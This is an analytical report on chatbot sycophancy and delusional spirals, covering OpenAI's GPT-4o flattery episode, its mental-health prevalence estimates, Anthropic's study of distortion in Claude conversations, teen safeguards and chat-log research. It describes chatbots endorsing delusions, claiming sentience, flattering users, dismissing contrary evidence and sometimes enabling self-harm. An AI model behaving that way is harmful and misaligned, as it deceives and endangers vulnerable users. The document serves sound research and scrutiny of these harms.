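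Mass use therefore revealed the two problems at very different speeds. OpenAI reacted to the flattery in about two days. It publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations only five months after the March emails, after the parents of a teenager who had died sued it. It released its first estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania in October, two months later.

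The delay isn't surprising. People want to share funny screenshots, which need no context, but a delusional spiral happens slowly and in private. Someone who does ask for help is more likely to turn to a relative or a doctor than to the company, and a relative or doctor can't tell from one case whether there are others.

### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

OpenAI says that evaluations can't catch everything, and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its tests missed. There is some truth in this, because no developer can write a test for a problem that nobody has imagined.

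But people had already imagined this failure. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Georgetown Law points to two sets of test questions that anyone could download, one from Anthropic and one from Sharma and colleagues. OpenAI says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the launch.

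Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, makes the same criticism in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025). He thinks OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy", but he also asks what such tests would have shown. Someone would still have had to decide how much sycophancy was too much, and OpenAI had already overruled one warning because its other measures looked good.

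A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) calls the psychological harm "foreseeable and preventable" and claims that OpenAI released the update because it would increase daily return rates. The public evidence doesn't quite establish that motive. The return rate counted in HH's favour, but so did users' preference for its replies, and OpenAI says only that it relied on positive signals from users.

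Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the New York Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She was talking about the general risk of training chatbots to keep people coming back. In 2020, when the app Replika was using OpenAI's technology to provide artificial companions, Krueger tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance. Employees then argued about whether adults should be free to use such companions, and OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

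The critics are clearly right about the flattery. The danger was well known, OpenAI's own rules prohibited the behaviour, and testing for it would have taken little effort. Their case about the harm to vulnerable users is weaker. OpenAI had good reason to expect that some people would come to depend on an agreeable chatbot, but it couldn't infer from this how many would become delusional or what their conversations would look like.

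A sycophancy test might not have prevented that harm. If it had stopped the release of HH, users would have stayed on GG, which was also a danger to some people. To discover that danger, OpenAI would have had to test GG with simulated vulnerable users or search real conversations for signs of distress. It could have done either by early 2025, and the emails in March were a good reason to start.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

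OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in August 2025. GPT-5 was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. Many users found it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. After users protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from this backlash, which spread under the hashtag #keep4o. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed some form of attachment to the model, such as companionship. Others came from people who had built their work around GPT-4o's habits and lost the model without notice, or who objected that paying customers should be able to choose their tools. Among people who posted publicly, attachment was an important motive but far from the only one.

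Users' attachment to a model can make a safety problem harder to fix. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. The paper compared generations of GPT models to test the complaint that newer ones had lost their empathy, and concluded that they had not. But users who miss GPT-4o may miss its constant agreement, which is easy to mistake for empathy.

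The protests also put commercial pressure on OpenAI. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5 per cent increase in daily active users by the end of the year. That month, Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again.

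OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and support for creative work that users had missed, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT daily, that is probably still several hundred thousand people. The share was also higher among people who could choose the model, since most users had no paid subscription.

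The second removal angered users again, and a TechRadar headline quoted calls to cancel subscriptions. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to software developers through its API, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described people trying to recreate it. Anyone who succeeds will use it without the protections OpenAI has since added to the ChatGPT app, such as reminders to take a break during long sessions.

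## What companies count in live conversations

In March 2025 OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for psychological distress. By October it was, and it published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal intent, or unusual attachment to ChatGPT. Outside researchers can measure how often a chatbot fails with a simulated manic user, but they can't produce estimates like these because only the company can search its users' conversations.

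### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

OpenAI gave each estimate both as a share of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week and as a share of messages.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Of 800 million weekly users, 0.07 per cent is 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent is 1.2 million. OpenAI's safety team took the psychosis and attachment figures from a statistical sample of conversations after GPT-5's release in August, according to a press report relayed in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. They therefore don't cover the months when the more sycophantic GPT-4o was the default.

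For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general. Dividing one by the other therefore wouldn't show how much of these users' conversation is about suicide.

The three groups can't be added up either, because some people show more than one kind of sign, according to OpenAI. The share of users in at least one group could be anywhere from 0.15 per cent (1.2 million people), if the groups overlap as much as possible, to 0.37 per cent (about 3 million), if they don't overlap at all.

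A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. If the same 560,000 of 800 million people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the total for the year would be 560,000. If everyone instead recovered after four weeks and others took their place, 13 different groups would be affected in a year, or about 7 million people.

### How far off the estimates could be

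OpenAI's system both raises false alarms and misses real cases, so the true share depends on its precision and recall:

true share = flagged share × precision / recall

Suppose 0.07 per cent is the share of users the system flagged. If half the flags are right and the system catches half the real cases, the two errors cancel out and the true share is also 0.07 per cent. If a quarter of the flags are right and the system catches 80 per cent of real cases, the true share is 0.02 per cent. If 90 per cent of the flags are right but the system catches only 30 per cent of real cases, the true share is 0.21 per cent. OpenAI published neither its precision nor its recall and didn't say whether it had corrected its estimates for them.

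The result also depends on what counts as a sign. In its detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, OpenAI treats an isolated delusion as less severe than psychosis or mania. The 0.07 per cent may therefore exclude someone who has come to believe one false thing with ChatGPT's help but is otherwise well. That could leave out many people in delusional spirals.

OpenAI expects to keep revising these guides and warns that its estimates may change materially as a result. If it reported a lower figure next year, such as 0.05 per cent, readers couldn't tell whether fewer people were in trouble or the definition had narrowed.

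### Before and after the October update

The same announcement reported how much an update to GPT-5 had improved ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI measured the improvement using live traffic, clinicians' ratings of replies, and automated tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

| Area | Fall in non-compliant replies, live traffic | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings | Compliant replies in the test, before and after |
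|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

A reply is non-compliant if it doesn't fully meet the standard in OpenAI's guides, so it may be dangerous or may only lack a recommended step. For the live and test results, OpenAI compared the new model with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o.

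The test contains only deliberately hard cases, so the August model's score of 27 per cent doesn't show that it mishandled almost three-quarters of all its conversations with people in psychosis or mania. Suppose a model handles 950 out of 1,000 such conversations well and 50 badly. If a tester builds a test from 40 of the bad ones and 15 of the good ones, the model will score 27 per cent, even though it does well 95 per cent of the time.

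The choice of test conversations can also exaggerate an improvement. If testers pick ones where the old model happened to fail, even a second attempt by the same model will score better, as GPT-4o did in the study by Moore and colleagues. How much this affected OpenAI's scores depends on which models it used to choose the cases.

The model may also have learned to meet the test's standard and little else, because OpenAI uses its guides both to teach the model and to track its performance. The clinicians' ratings are a better check because they don't come from an automated grader, and they show the smallest improvement. But the clinicians belonged to a network that OpenAI had recruited, and they rated a separate set of difficult conversations, so the smaller improvement doesn't prove that the automated scores are inflated.

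Clinicians also disagreed about what a good reply is. Their judgements of whether a reply was desirable matched 71 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for two people tossing coins. A compliance score of 97 per cent therefore means that 97 per cent of replies met one written standard, and reasonable experts might still find some of those replies undesirable.

### What a 65 per cent cut leaves

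The reduction measured in live traffic matters more to users than the test scores, but OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) cites research that ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If 0.01 per cent of those messages showed signs of psychosis or mania, that was 260,000 a day.

If ChatGPT had answered one in 100 of these messages badly, a 65 per cent cut would reduce bad replies from 2,600 a day to 910. If it had answered half of them badly, the number would fall from 130,000 to 45,500. Both outcomes fit OpenAI's announcement, but the problem would have been fairly small to begin with in the first case and would still be very serious in the second.

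Growth in users also offsets part of the gain. The update left 35 per cent of the original bad replies. If nothing else had changed, the rise from 800 million weekly users to 1.2 billion would have brought the number of bad replies back to more than half of the original by September 2026.

Between the two periods OpenAI compared, it changed more than the model. It also began sending sensitive conversations to safer models, offered crisis lines more widely and added reminders to take a break. OpenAI credits the 65 per cent reduction for suicide and self-harm to the new model and these safeguards together. Not knowing how much each contributed matters mainly to other developers deciding which measure to copy, and less to someone who only wants to know whether ChatGPT became safer.

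A phased rollout would allow a fairer comparison, because some users get the new version before others. If the rate of bad replies really fell from 10 to 3.5 per cent, the standard A/B formula requires only about 230 relevant conversations with each version, all from different users. OpenAI has far more than that every week, but finding them reliably is hard.

Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had asked what a sycophancy test would have shown, wasn't satisfied with the announcement. In a New York Times essay described in Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*, he argued that OpenAI wasn't doing enough about these problems and called for evidence that they were under control. The most useful evidence would be the starting rates and the automated grader's error rates. OpenAI must have had the starting rates to calculate the reductions, so publishing them would have taken little extra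 work.

Even a complete set of these figures would describe only what ChatGPT wrote and leave out what happened to the person reading it. Robin Feldman, a law professor at the University of California, credited OpenAI for its openness but cautioned that someone in crisis may not take in a warning on a screen. Her comments appear in Press.lv's Russian-language report *OpenAI раскрыла долю пользователей с признаками психоза и суицидальных мыслей*.

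### Newer results on long conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI also said its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in long, difficult conversations. A year later it reported that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 per cent of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 per cent for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The earlier model's score provides a baseline, which OpenAI did not give when it reported a 50 per cent improvement in long conversations elsewhere in 2026.

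If failures were independent, a model that complied in 99 per cent of replies would give at least one non-compliant reply in 39 per cent of conversations with 50 replies. At 86 per cent compliance, almost every such conversation would contain one. The simulated users may be more difficult than real ones, so neither compliance rate measures how models behave in real use.

Digital Trends also mentions two outside studies. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These findings make it more believable that the models have improved, but they don't show how much failures in live traffic have fallen.

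### Anthropic's count of 1.5 million Claude conversations

Anthropic studied how conversations could affect users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma, who also led the 2023 study of sycophancy, and Miles McCain both worked at Anthropic.

They wanted to know how often a conversation might lead someone to believe something false (*reality distortion*), make moral judgements that aren't really their own (*value judgement distortion*) or act against their values (*action distortion*). For example, a user might let Claude decide whether their partner is a bad person, or send a break-up message that Claude wrote and regret it at once.

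Language models read the conversations, so the researchers could work with ratings and summaries instead of private chats. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical tasks, and users with malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for the three kinds of distortion. It used the same scale for four circumstances that might make distortion more likely: the user treating Claude as an authority, being attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable.

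If the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that the distortion had occurred, or been *actualised*. Finally, it summarised the conversations, and the researchers grouped similar summaries to see what was happening in the conversations.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability | about 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
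| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% | 720 |
| Actualised action distortion | 0.018% | 270 |

Severe reality distortion potential means that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or gave the user made-up information. Judging by the summaries, it mostly confirmed delusions, agreeing for instance that strangers and relatives were conspiring against the user, or that the user was a prophet. In most groups of such conversations, the distortion grew as the exchange went on. Users asked for confirmation, received it and built further claims on it, much as in a delusional spiral.

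The risk varied greatly by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations, the share was below 1 per cent. An average over all of Claude's traffic therefore greatly understates the risk in personal conversations.

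### Potential harm and actual harm

Most of these figures measure potential harm rather than actual harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls access to medicines and knows far more than the patient. The doctor could mislead the patient, but most visits do no harm. Similarly, if Claude confirms someone's suspicion that a colleague is plotting against them, the person may believe Claude, ignore it or ask a friend.

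Opus could record actual harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. Some users wrote that Claude had opened their eyes and described acting on their beliefs, for example by ending a relationship, moving house or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most of them still held those beliefs and expressed no regret. People who had sent messages written by Claude more often regretted it, sometimes immediately.

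Sharma and colleagues grouped summaries of about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. About one in ten of these, or 720, were actualised, meaning that they led to actual distortion. Dividing 0.048 by 0.076 gives almost two-thirds, but that is not the share of severe cases that were actualised, because the actualised cases include conversations with only moderate potential.

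The researchers think the figures for actualised distortion are probably too low, because many people never return to tell Claude what happened. That is a good reason, but the figures could also be too high. Opus has only the conversation to go on, and a person who says that someone is following them may be right. If Opus wrongly found signs of actualised distortion in a tenth of those 7,200 conversations, those errors would account for the entire count. The study's 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.045 to 0.052 per cent, covers only chance variation in which conversations the researchers sampled, not rating errors.

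In validation, more than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale this allows a lot of error. A rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the correct answer except when that was "severe". Haiku's screening also removed slightly more than 10 per cent of the conversations rated moderate or severe. The researchers say that the study gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

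### Users approved of the conversations that worried the researchers

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. The share was well below average only when users showed signs, often including regret, that their values or actions had actually been distorted.

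This fits what happened with the April 2025 update, but it doesn't prove that the distortion itself pleased people. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful version of it. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

Anthropic, like other developers, trains a *preference model* instead of using such ratings in their raw form. This model predicts which reply people would prefer and can supply a reward signal. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 prompts that might draw out distorting replies and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of these 32 times, and a preference model chose the best answer. Its choices contained about as many distorting replies as a random selection would have. On these prompts, then, the reward signal would neither have made the problem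 much worse nor corrected it.

Anthropic keeps the rated conversations longer than others, so they could also be used to study change over time. The share with moderate or severe distortion potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the rise, since the share also increased within the riskiest topics.

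Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the new models, because it was gradual and the people giving ratings may have changed. For example, as Claude made fewer ordinary mistakes, fewer people would have left a thumbs down about them, and personal conversations would have made up a larger share of the remaining feedback.

### Failures without complaints

If users often approve of harmful replies, a company that waits for complaints will miss many of them. Potts and Sudhof tried to measure how many failures of any kind pass without a complaint. They took 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish them. They then used Claude Opus 4.6 to assess whether something had gone wrong in each conversation and whether the user had shown any sign of it.

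Opus found a failure in 62,557 conversations. In 79 per cent of these, or about half of all the conversations, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The problem was visible in 12 per cent of the failures, and the rest were mixed. A company that looked only for frustration, corrections or complaints would have missed most failures.

The result partly reflects how people use chatbots. In 63 per cent of the conversations Potts and Sudhof studied, the user wrote only one message and so never objected to the answer. In the longer conversations, 50 per cent of failures were silent. Potts and Sudhof also define failure broadly, counting a polished answer to a question slightly different from the one asked.

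The judging also has a weak point, because two models can agree on a failure label even if the summary they both read is wrong. Two models agreed in 94 per cent of cases when both saw only a summary, which was a short list of warning signs that they and a third model had earlier found in the conversation. They agreed in 86 per cent when they read the conversation itself.

The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from about 42 per cent to less than 10 per cent, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

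None of this measures harm to vulnerable people, and the researchers excluded sexually explicit conversations and attempts to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. But a conversation in which ChatGPT confirms a person's delusion would fit their definition of an invisible failure almost perfectly, so a low number of complaints is very weak evidence that such failures are rare.

### Why 0.07 per cent and 0.076 per cent don't match

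OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania and Anthropic's for severe reality distortion potential are almost identical, but they measure different things. OpenAI looked for signs of illness in the user, whatever ChatGPT replied, while Anthropic looked for replies that could mislead the user, whether or not the user was ill. If ChatGPT responded perfectly to everyone in a manic episode, OpenAI's figure would stay the same, but a figure calculated with Anthropic's method would fall.

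The units also differ, since OpenAI counted people over a week and Anthropic counted conversations. Suppose every Claude user has ten conversations a week. If each flagged conversation came from a different person, 0.076 per cent of conversations would mean 0.76 per cent of users. If the affected people had only flagged conversations, the share of users would also be 0.076 per cent.

A chatbot's overall distortion rate also depends on what people use it for. Suppose two chatbots behave identically, with a distortion rate of 0.5 per cent in technical conversations and 8 per cent in personal ones. If personal conversations make up a tenth of the first chatbot's total and three-tenths of the second's, their overall rates are 1.25 per cent and 2.75 per cent. The second would look far more dangerous in a league table, although any given user would face the same risk with either.

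Companies could make their results easier to compare by reporting them by topic and by using the prompts and rating scales that Anthropic published for others to apply to their own traffic. They have little reason to volunteer, because publishing can bring bad press, as when OpenAI's announcement led to headlines about hundreds of thousands of users in crisis. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames the "intentional opacity" of the big technology companies for much of what the public, clinicians and policymakers still don't know.

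### Finding minors by how they use ChatGPT

OpenAI's October estimates didn't give separate figures for minors. To count or protect minors, the company first has to identify them, and people can enter a false date of birth when they sign up. In January 2026 it therefore began introducing a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the model's inputs, including the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and how its use changes over time. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about.

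ChatGPT limits content such as depictions of self-harm, romantic role-play and advice on extreme dieting if the model classifies a user as possibly a minor or if OpenAI isn't confident about the user's age. Misclassified adults can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

Neither document gives an error rate, and the help page says only that age prediction is "not perfect". The only public figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. At times, the system misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week would not get the extra protections. The system may have improved since then.

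The opposite error puts adults in the version for teenagers, and some have complained of being stuck there, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*. No rate is available for this error, but even a low one would matter because the large majority of users are adults. If there were 800 million adult users and the system misjudged 5 per cent of them (an invented figure), 40 million adults would join the 88 million minors it had correctly identified. Almost a third of the accounts in the teenage group would then belong to adults, so any statistics about "teenagers" would partly describe adults.

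OpenAI can also correct one of these errors more easily than the other, because an adult with unwanted restrictions has a reason to verify their age and a teenager mistaken for an adult does not. The missed teenagers may also be atypical. A model that uses time of day and topic could overestimate the age of a teenager who writes about adult problems in the middle of the night, and that teenager might need more protection than most.

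### Do the safeguards for teenagers work?

In August 2026 OpenAI started moving accounts it identified as under 18 to a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't use romantic language or imply that it has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). In October it published its first report on teenage use. Teenagers spent an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2 per cent used it for more than three hours without a break (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026).

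The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but we can learn little from it about those at risk. If the estimate of 100 million users under 18 is right, just under 2 per cent of them is still close to 2 million people.

OpenAI also reported that teenagers took a break or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where they saw a break reminder. Many conversations would have ended by then anyway. If 40 per cent would have, the reminder changed the outcome in at most one conversation in ten. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by withholding it from a small random share of users and comparing the two groups.

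Outside testers got much worse results for another safeguard. Parents can link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert if ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by the non-profit Common Sense Media in October 2026, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play. But no alerts arrived when testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts.

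OpenAI objected that the alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. If 12 independent accounts with active alerts produce none, the 95 per cent upper limit on the alert rate is 22 per cent, which is low enough to rule out a system that usually works. If the alerts were active on only four of the 12 accounts, the limit rises to 53 per cent.

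The Korea Times adds that alerts did arrive for test accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI may have set a high threshold on purpose, because a false alarm here does more harm than an extra case in a statistical estimate. It leads a parent to think their child may be in danger and reveals something about a private conversation. A higher threshold frightens fewer families without cause, but a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time may not set off an alert. OpenAI faces the same choice with adults, who have been able since May 2026 to name an emergency contact for ChatGPT to notify (t3n, *Mehr Sicherheit in ChatGPT*, 2026).

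## Chat logs, clinical case reports and lawsuits

OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, but the estimate does not cover their earlier months of conversation with ChatGPT or what happened to them afterwards. Evidence on both comes from individual cases: chat logs that users gave to researchers, doctors' reports on their patients, and lawsuits.

### The chat logs of 19 users

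*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) is the most detailed study of such logs. A team led by Jared Moore at Stanford University collected the chats of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some had already appeared in news stories, and many came from the Human Line Project, a support group that Etienne Brisson started in 2025 after someone close to him had a breakdown while using ChatGPT.

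The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. One person accounts for almost a third of the messages, spread over 19 months. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

The researchers drew up 28 codes for what a message can contain, and a language model applied them to every message.

| Content of the message | Average share |
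|---|---|
| User expresses a delusional belief | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot endorses a delusional belief | 29.4% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |

These are averages over the 19 people, so someone with 125 messages counts as much as someone with 121,415. Pooling all the messages instead makes little difference to the figures for delusions, but it raises the share of chatbot messages expressing romantic interest from 9.1 per cent to about 21.5 per cent, so romance must have been concentrated among the heaviest users.

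The researchers also classed more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but that category includes ordinary encouragement and summaries of what the user has just said, which a good listener also provides. The study has no logs from unharmed users, so it can't show how far these conversations differed from normal ones.

### How reliable the figures are

To check the labels, people judged 560 of the messages without seeing the model's answers. They confirmed 13 of the 14 messages that the model had labelled as claims of sentience, but only 8 of the 12 it had labelled as users' delusional beliefs. They also found 2 more messages with such beliefs that the model had missed. Correcting for both kinds of error would lower the 15.5 per cent to about 13 per cent, but this correction is rough because it depends on only 20 messages.

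The results on people in crisis need more caution. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. Within the next three messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2 per cent of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent. In 9.9 per cent of cases it encouraged or enabled self-harm.

Two researchers read every user message the model had flagged as suicidal and confirmed 69 of the 81, but they didn't do the same for the chatbots' replies. In the check of 560 messages, people confirmed only 3 of the 10 replies that the model had flagged as enabling self-harm, so the 9.9 per cent could be much too high. The cases also come from very few people, since only three participants wrote more than four suicidal messages.

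Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbot then encouraged or enabled violence, 17 per cent in the text and 33.3 per cent in a chart caption. The 17 per cent is probably a mix-up, because the same caption gives 16.7 per cent as the share of cases in which the chatbot *discouraged* violence. The authors' later summary keeps the 33.3 per cent. But here too, people had confirmed only 3 of the 10 replies flagged as enabling violence, so that figure may be too high.

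The paper has smaller discrepancies. It reports in one place that all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot and in another that 15 did. Both can be true, because 15 is the number who did so in at least five messages. The paper also reports that four participants gave their age and sex, but lists these details for five.

### Romance and long conversations

The rest of a conversation tended to be more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50 per cent longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. The researchers suggest that such messages may keep people talking.

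The analysis can't establish whether romance prolonged the conversations or people who were already talking for hours were more likely to become attached. It compares messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through a conversation, where the remaining length is half the total. The result therefore means only that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The baseline is the average over all users, including those who rarely wrote anything romantic, so some of the increase reflects differences between users.

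### How a delusional spiral develops

The logs record what users and chatbots wrote, and interviews can add what the users remember thinking. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such an episode. The two studies give a fairly consistent picture, although not everyone goes through every stage.

People usually turned to the chatbot first for help with work or a creative project, and only later for emotional support, role-play or joint work on a big theory. One participant in the log study began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

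In the logs, the chatbot often restated what the user had said, added something to it, and told the user that they were unique and that the idea had enormous implications. The user then built on this larger version in their next message. In one conversation about physics, the chatbot explained a point wrongly, and the user came to believe that they had invented a way to see into the future.

Meanwhile, the user's view of the chatbot changes in ways that make its praise much more convincing. Some people Yang and colleagues interviewed began to treat it as an intellectual authority, and some came to believe it was alive. In the log study, all 19 users treated the chatbot as a person at some point.

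A chatbot can help users explain away their doubts. One user, who believed the chatbot was conscious, showed it articles and the opinions of people they knew that contradicted this belief. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others wanted to suppress. A user who believes this can start to distrust sceptical friends.

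Eventually the belief affects the rest of the person's life. The user with the theory about the future decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot praised the decision. People interviewed by Yang and colleagues had publicised their work or tried to patent it. Some had also lost sleep or money or damaged their relationships. Losing sleep is especially worrying because it can trigger or worsen mania.

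This order is partly a reconstruction, because the interviewees described events after they had come to see them as delusional, and hindsight can make a few muddled months look like a steady progression. Nobody knows how many other users went through the first two stages and then lost interest.

### What keeps a spiral going

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used almost the same messages from the 19 users to examine whether the chatbot pushes users deeper into a delusion or merely echoes people who would have got there anyway. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, and fitted a statistical model in which every message endorsing a delusion makes later ones more likely. This effect fades with time, and the model estimates its initial strength and half-life separately for each direction of influence.

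| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life, in messages | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Strength and average effect are in log-odds, where an increase of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds that a message endorses a delusion. The half-life is in messages, counting only those from the party being influenced.

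A delusional message from the user strongly affects the chatbot's next reply but has almost no effect a few replies later. The chatbot's own delusional messages influence its later ones for much longer. They were also more frequent, making up 28.6 per cent of its messages compared with 15.3 per cent of the users', which helps their effects accumulate. For about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its earlier statements alone had raised the odds that the message would be delusional at least sevenfold.

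Mehta and colleagues then removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, and the model fitted the data significantly worse. This supports a feedback loop but doesn't prove one. If a person's mania is getting worse by the hour, their messages will become more delusional whatever the chatbot writes, and the chatbot's replies may predict the change without causing it. The labels might also exaggerate the link between neighbouring messages, because the labelling model was given the three messages before each one and could carry an error from one to the next.

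An experiment could settle the question, but researchers would have to try to make people delusional. Mehta and colleagues recommend that developers at least test whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply. In the SIM-VAIL experiment, replacing one bad reply improved the later ones only slightly, which suggests that recovering is hard.

Starting a new conversation should help, since the chatbot's earlier statements would no longer be part of its input. But a memory feature or the user can bring some of them back. One participant in the log study had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted the message into one conversation after another.

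### What doctors have reported

Doctors can add what a chat log leaves out, such as a diagnosis, a medical history and what happened after treatment. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs showed that the chatbot had validated and encouraged this belief. She went to hospital agitated, and her delusions disappeared after she was treated with antipsychotic medication.

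She had several other risk factors. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she hadn't slept for several days when she became convinced that he had left behind a digital version of himself, according to *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, an article from Pierre's university, UCSF. She also took prescription stimulants, which can contribute to psychosis. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who wasn't involved in the case, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

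Three months later, after going back to using chatbots heavily, she became psychotic again and briefly returned to hospital. When doctors suspect a drug has caused a reaction, they find it informative if the reaction stops when the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient resumes it. This case looks similar, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted the stimulants, and any of the three changes could have brought the psychosis back.

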